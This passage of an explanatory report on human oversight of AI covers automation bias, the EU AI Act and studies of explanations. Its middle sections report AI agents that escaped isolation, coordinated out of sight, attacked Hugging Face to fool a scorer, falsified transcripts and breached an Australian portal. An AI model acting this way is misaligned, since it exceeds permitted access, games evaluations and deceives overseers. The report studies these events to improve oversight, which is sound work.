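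|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Doesn't check | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2% | Checks | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6% | 40% | Checks | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 4% | Doesn't check | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A wrong belief does harm only when it and the truth fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. An overseer who believes the figure is 6% when it is actually 40% is badly wrong about the system, but she is still right to check. The same belief could mislead her in a decision with a different threshold, such as whether to stop using the system.

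The threshold also depends on the stakes and on how many errors the checks catch. If a missed error cost 10,000, the threshold would be 0.05%, so she should check even if she believed the error rate was 2% rather than 10%. If checks caught only half of the errors, each check would be worth half as much, and the threshold in the original example would rise from 5% to 10%.

The rule doesn't account for what an overseer learns by checking. If she believes that 10% of outputs contain errors but the true rate is 2%, she will find about two errors in her first hundred checks and can start checking less. If she believes the rate is 2% but it is really 10%, she doesn't check, so she may never discover her mistake unless she learns of the errors some other way. Too much trust can therefore last longer than too little. She could guard against this by checking one output in ten at random. If the true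 rate were 2% after all, this would raise her average cost per output by only 0.3.

### Noticing errors and accepting them anyway

The rule also assumes that people act on what they believe. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, writers who had learned how the AI assistant worked left more errors in their letters than those who had not. The researchers had set the assistant to put one mistake into 40% of the suggestions it displayed, and in interviews, participants from both groups said they had noticed the mistakes. At that error rate, and with each suggestion taking a few seconds to read, anyone who cared much about grammar had good reason to read every one.

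A belief that the assistant was faultless therefore can't explain why the writers accepted faulty suggestions. Those who knew how it worked rated its suggestions as slightly freer of errors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as one explanation, but also that checking less may have been a reasonable response to the task. Participants had 15 minutes to write about 300 words, with 5 more if they asked, and may have cared more about content than spelling. In terms of the rule, they may have thought a missed error would do little harm. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone and found no significant difference between the groups.

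Native language could also explain part of the result. By chance, 16 of the 24 writers who learned only how to use the assistant were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the other group. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language affected how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but the error count for the finished letters also includes the writers' own mistakes.

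Understanding the system had no detectable effect on how often people asked for suggestions, what share they accepted or how much they edited them. Both groups also felt equally in control. They said this was mostly because the interface let them choose when to ask for a suggestion and whether to take it. An operator who says she feels in control may likewise be thinking of the options on her screen, which give her little information about how many errors she is missing.

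### Do professionals catch more errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

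In the right conditions, professionals can avoid following incorrect automated advice (commission errors). De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers who used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. Some scores were wrong because the software had miscalculated information about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. The workers were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report*, the workers could look up the correct information in the agency's data systems and had enough autonomy to act on it.

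The child-welfare evidence comes from real decisions, but it covers only one agency and a much simpler system than a chatbot. The records made checking easy and effective. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also had relevant skills, but with so little time to check, they approved many wrong answers. If the child-welfare agency had let the software close low-scoring cases automatically, even skilled workers would have had no chance to catch a score that was too low.

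In national security, a missed error can do enormous harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy, which trains army officers, with the general public. The military group was less prone to automation bias and had better-calibrated views of AI. The paper concludes that an army that wants to adopt AI won't necessarily use flawed systems, and that training can reduce the risk.

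People at a military academy may not behave like experienced commanders in a crisis. The paper also points out that automation bias in individual operators is only one source of risk, because senior officers decide how an organisation uses AI. For example, if they allow ten seconds for each decision, an operator who suspects an error may not have time to look for it.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

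Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
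- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

One objection is that people often can't do all this. In the cover-letter experiment, people who understood the assistant or noticed its mistakes still accepted some. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to resist it either. Rismani and colleagues add that AI systems change so often that it is hard to say what a correct mental model would be.

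If people can't catch errors, requiring them to try may do little good. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and an official's checks catch only one error in ten. With the same costs as before, each check costs 5 and prevents an average loss of only 2. The official's presence could still make the public trust the system more, even though it would be hardly any safer. Participants in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues expected far fewer failures when a person made the final decision.

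The child-welfare workers are a good counterexample to this objection because they could compare the score with records that did not depend on it, and they had the authority to disagree. Article 14 also requires the provider to meet its duty through the system's design, so it can't just tell staff to be careful. The objection is stronger when overseers see only the output or have only seconds to decide.

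### Who knew what before and after the Hugging Face attack

The person in charge of a decision may not know what a colleague has already seen. This happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by late May the agents had found ways around both restrictions and were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that staff received an alert in June. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows what the company knew a few days after the attack. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms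 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the message board | OpenAI |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board | They let the evaluation continue | Axios |
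| 5 July | The security team knew that a shared service had failed, but its leaders did not know about the message board | They repaired the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | The evaluation continued | Forlini |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose | It told the public, having already reported the attack to law enforcement | Hugging Face |
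| 17 July | OpenAI still did not know that it was responsible | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Forlini |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity | It began stopping the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI |

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had direct evidence that the agents were communicating, but the leaders handling the outage did not. More observation would have helped them only if someone had passed on the results. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

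Nobody has published what the on-call staff believed on 27 June. They might have thought the agents were causing a minor nuisance inside a closed system, and then letting the evaluation run would have seemed sensible. But if an attack on another company is 1,000 times as bad as a pause, and a pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. In fairness, the staff had to judge the alert without the hindsight that readers now have.

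Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine but could not tell from them who was responsible. Its disclosure said the model behind the attack might be either one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an openly available one without restrictions. Neither was right, because the agents came from a developer's own internal test. OpenAI had approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack.

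OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts so that responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer have to believe an activity is dangerous before they stop it, so a mistaken belief about the agents should do less harm. But a person or program still has to classify the alert as severe first.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it already knew about the incident, so a future incident that looked different would be a harder test.

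### A new account of the motive

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Journalists repeated this explanation. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that they had broken in to steal solutions.

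METR then examined the evidence with a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They expected the automated scorer to reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and find a way to fool it.

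The agents were mistaken about the scorer. According to OpenAI, its version did not check how the agents had obtained an answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The first account had misled specialists too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, lists five things she had wrong before she saw the evidence. She had assumed that the agents wanted answer keys and that a few of them had escaped separately. She had also read that agents were leaving each other notes, but thought this might be a garbled description of something more ordinary. She had based these beliefs on OpenAI's first statement and the press, and corrected them when she could read the agents' messages and reasoning.

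The agents' motive affects what an overseer should fix. If agents only want the answers, a developer can store the answers more securely. That would not stop agents that already have the answers and want to deceive the scorer. Trusting those agents' records would also be a mistake. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people investigating an incident would read the same transcripts.

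In a report published the same day, OpenAI only partly adopts this account. It still calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but it also says most agents already had the right answer and in many cases continued because of concern about the scorer. With hundreds of agents involved, both motives may have contributed.

METR's view was also incomplete. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledges worrying that a harsh report might discourage other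 developers from inviting outsiders.

Several major decisions came before the public could read any of this. By late July, OpenAI had deactivated the model that led the attack, and it later paused some training of models intended for release. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in the week of METR's report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. The revised account of the motive probably matters little to the subpoena, since a break-in deserves investigation whatever the motive.

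OpenAI announced on 26 August that it was expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This fits the evidence, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI may have drawn on METR's findings before they were published, since the investigators had already sent it private reports.

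### The breach that Australia heard about 84 days later

While reviewing its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that on 18 June an agent had also gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the government says it has found no sign that personal information was exposed.

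OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and notified the agency that runs the portal 30 days later, on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the widely reported 84-day delay fits only June.) OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts.

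For the first 54 days, better monitoring at OpenAI or in Australia might have revealed the Medicare breach. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew about it but the Australian government did not. OpenAI had known for 15 days when it published its long account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. METR's investigation could not have revealed the breach, which fell outside the dates it covered. OpenAI may have needed time to understand what it had found, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The portal's weakness remained throughout, and anyone else could have found it.

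The news also spread slowly within Australia. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, and the agency took five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity experts. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed further delays in Canberra. According to KBIA, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

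Two days after the briefing, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public. He said he assumed the agent's interest in medicine spending had commercial reasons, although OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation. A company looking for commercially useful data is a more familiar idea than an AI agent breaking into a government system to answer a test question. Someone who accepted the commercial explanation might look for a motive in OpenAI's business plans and pay less attention to how the company tests its models.

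Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the breach's impact relatively minor but was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to do it. The government closed the portal, moved the data to a more secure system and set up a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. It will also examine why Australia's security agencies did not detect the breach before OpenAI reported it.

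## What makes an overseer's picture of an AI system more accurate?

A faster report would have told Australian officials about the Medicare breach sooner, but it might not have helped them predict what OpenAI's agents would do next. Researchers have tried to give people a more accurate mental model of an AI system by explaining its individual outputs, describing where it fails, letting people practise predicting its behaviour, and having it state how sure it is. Any of these can make people feel better informed, so the useful test is whether they then predict the system's behaviour better.

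Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a system will do, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, the output and an explanation, then predicts what the system would do if the input were different. Counterfactual simulation is closer to oversight, because an overseer usually has to apply what she knows about one case to another.

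Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that testing how well people predict a system's behavior can give misleading conclusions about which explanations help them make decisions. That is a good reason to judge a diagnostic tool by the diagnoses doctors make with it. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a system has to forecast what it will do. Several of the experiments below measured only decisions, so they are indirect evidence of how well people can make such forecasts.

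### Explanations of individual outputs

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the recommendation.

Earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was far better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI were right 75% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it.

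When Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy overall. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. In the beer and law tasks, such explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes.

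These AI systems were classifiers that predate ChatGPT. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 308 American adults and answers from a fictional language model, named Theta like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that people usually get wrong. The last column of this table is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong:

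| What Theta gave | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy if half of Theta's answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. But sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

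People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. An overseer can look for such contradictions without knowing the subject, but the explanations for most of the wrong answers contained none.

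Theta's explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct but did not describe how a model had arrived at it, so a reader might learn about Brazil from them without learning anything about the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested prediction directly by showing 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asking how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question. The volunteers then predicted again, this time with GPT-4's explanation.

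The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as a benefit but acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question. They did harm when they were persuasive but irrelevant. For example, after reading GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one volunteer felt sure that it would call police work dangerous.

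Because studies with people are hard to scale up, researchers often ask other AI models to make the predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of themselves made these AI predictors 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour, which matter more to an overseer, and found that ordinary explanations helped none of the five AI predictors. When the researchers trained models to explain themselves, the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong and misled the stronger predictors.

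Neither result shows what a person would have predicted. In the study by Hong and Roth, an AI predictor agreed with the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that AI predictors can bypass the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also explain itself differently each time it runs on the same input.

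### Descriptions of where a system fails

An overseer might learn more from a plain statement of what a system gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such statements with 225 crowdworkers, who spotted fake hotel reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and said it was 90% accurate, but in the 30 cases each person saw, it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right and only 3 of 10 from two difficult groups. Some participants saw a warning on each difficult case, for example that the model confuses two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

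On the review and bird tasks, people with both the AI and the warnings did better than people without an AI. They did not do significantly better overall than people with the AI alone, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The warnings clearly helped with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer tended to copy its mistakes, while those who also saw the warning did not.

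For fake reviews, the warnings had no detectable effect on the reviews they covered, even though they contained nearly all the information people needed. If an AI chooses between two answers and is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI. A warning to an overseer should therefore include what to do about the failure as well as how often it occurs.

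Lessons about an AI system's failures have had mixed results with language models. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reports that such lessons raised people's accuracy by 5.4% on an image task but did not help them answer exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that the exam test used the wrong measure, since someone may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still copy its answer because they have no better one.

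They therefore asked 20 people, doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. After lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses, the participants judged the same questions again. Of the 20, 18 became better at anticipating failures, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88). But they became worse in some subjects:

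| Subject | Accuracy before lessons | Accuracy after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not fit. No comparison group judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the overall gain may have come from making a second attempt.

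Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which failures are worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers of this kind / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind / right answers of this kind

Suppose a benefits chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. It gets 30 of 60 questions about self-employed applicants wrong, so a warning about them has a coverage of 30% (30 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 1 (30 wrong answers to 30 correct ones). It also gets 80 of 500 "complicated" questions wrong. A warning about these has a coverage of 80% but an error ratio of only 0.19, and an official who followed it would distrust 420 correct answers.

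Simple warnings may become less useful as models improve. In a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics with an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%.

### Practice at predicting the system

People can also learn where a system fails by predicting what it will do and checking the result. People improved their mental models of IBM's programming assistant this way, by testing other users' comments. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), crowdworkers practised on selected examples before a test. About half worked out which cases the AI got wrong, and their performance improved. The other half did not, even though the AI was a classifier, which is easier to describe than a chatbot.

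That experiment is based on the idea that people judge a new case by similar cases they remember. If that is true, what they learn depends heavily on which cases they practise on.

Suppose two officials disagree about why a benefits chatbot makes mistakes. One thinks it struggles with long questions. The other thinks it struggles with rules that changed this year. Their beliefs imply these chances of a right answer:

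| Question | If length is the problem | If new rules are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Short, old rule | 95% | 95% |
| Long, new rule | 30% | 30% |
| Long, old rule | 30% | 95% |
| Short, new rule | 95% | 30% |

Bayes' rule for comparing the two beliefs is

odds after = odds before × P(result | length) / P(result | new rules)

If the officials ask the chatbot a long question about a new rule and it answers incorrectly, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.70, or 1, because a wrong answer is equally likely under both explanations. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should still think so, even after a hundred such failures. Yet both officials may feel that each failure confirms their own explanation.

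The two beliefs lead to different predictions about a long question on an old rule. If the chatbot answers it correctly, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.95, and the chance that length is the problem falls from 50% to 24%. If the chatbot then gets a short question about a new rule wrong, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.70, and the chance falls to about 2%. Questions for which both beliefs lead to the same prediction would not have changed the chance, however many the officials asked.

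Questions on which both officials expect the same result can still help measure the chatbot's overall error rate. They can also show that both officials are wrong, as they would if the chatbot often failed short questions about old rules. But ordinary use may offer few questions on which the officials expect different results, perhaps because people who ask about a new rule tend to describe their circumstances at length.

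Overseers should write down a prediction before seeing the system's answer. Otherwise, an overseer who believes the system fails because questions are long may see it fail on a short one, decide that the question was long, and learn nothing from the failure.

The choice of cases also affects how well people seem to understand a system. In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers without an explanation correctly predicted GPT-4's answers 82% of the time when the altered question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it changed an assumption behind the question. A company that tested its customers only on the easier kind could report accurate scores that overstate how well they understand its model.

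### Systems that say how sure they are

A language model can also warn people about its mistakes by saying "I am not sure" when it is likely to be wrong, but most don't do this reliably. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language models often express high certainty, and that people take a statement as confident when it includes no expression of uncertainty.

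Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Their 301 American participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The researchers looked at two qualities. One was calibration, which they measured by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence and averaging the gaps:

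calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For example, suppose someone is 90% confident in half of the answers, and 60% of those are right. She is 60% confident in the other half, and 50% of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

The other quality was discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An overseer needs both calibration and discrimination. If a model is right 60% of the time and she is 60% confident in every answer, she is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check.

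When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored only 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording matched throughout. With such a system, people might trust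 the wording more after seeing that it was reliable, or they might stop noticing it.

Participants judged the answers better but did not make better decisions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An overseer with expert colleagues or independent records could make better use of the same warning.

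Developers can train models to express uncertainty more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model initially stated high confidence in many of its wrong answers. After training, it more often stated low confidence when it was wrong. But the experiment involved no human readers, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that researchers also need to measure how people act on what a model says.

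Even perfectly calibrated confidence would show an overseer only how likely an answer is to be right. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the right answers, so accurate confidence in those answers would have given an overseer no hint of the attack.

### What to request without access to the system

Nearly all of these experiments tested lay users, and all of them let people see a system's outputs or cases it had handled, so none tested a legislator or regulator who sees neither. Explanations and expressions of confidence accompany individual outputs, so they are of little use to an overseer who sees no outputs. Practice and descriptions of the system's failures could help such an overseer more, if the overseer asks for the right material.

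She could ask for raw examples from real use, chosen at random by someone other than the developer, with private details removed. Her staff could then practise predicting the system's outputs without running the system. *ConSim* (2025) describes a suitable procedure in which people study examples with the system's outputs, then predict its outputs on new ones. Her staff could cover the outputs of the last 50 examples and predict them to find out how well they understood the system. A random sample will contain few rare failures, so she should also request a separate set of known failures.

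An overseer could also ask for failure rates by task. The AI that Cabrera and colleagues described as 90% accurate was right only 20% of the time on one kind of case, which the overall figure alone would not have shown. Each rate should come with the number of tests, because a system with no failures in 30 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%. The rates should also be specific to one system and version, since people who know how systems differ are less likely to blame one for another's faults.

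User complaints can't replace these figures. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that people who use generative AI tend to notice failures they experience directly. Few mentioned problems that arise earlier, such as in how a company collects its training data.

An overseer may learn most by requesting a test that she designs and an outside auditor runs. For example, two officials who disagree about whether a benefits chatbot struggles with long questions or with new rules could write 20 long questions about old rules and 20 short questions about new ones. If length is the problem, the chatbot should get about 6 of the long questions and 19 of the short ones right. If new rules are the problem, those scores should be reversed. The officials would need to know the benefits rules, but not how the chatbot works. They should keep the questions from the developer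 until the auditor has finished, so that the developer can't prepare the chatbot for them. If the chatbot gets about 12 right in each set, neither explanation fits, and the officials need a third before they write the next test.
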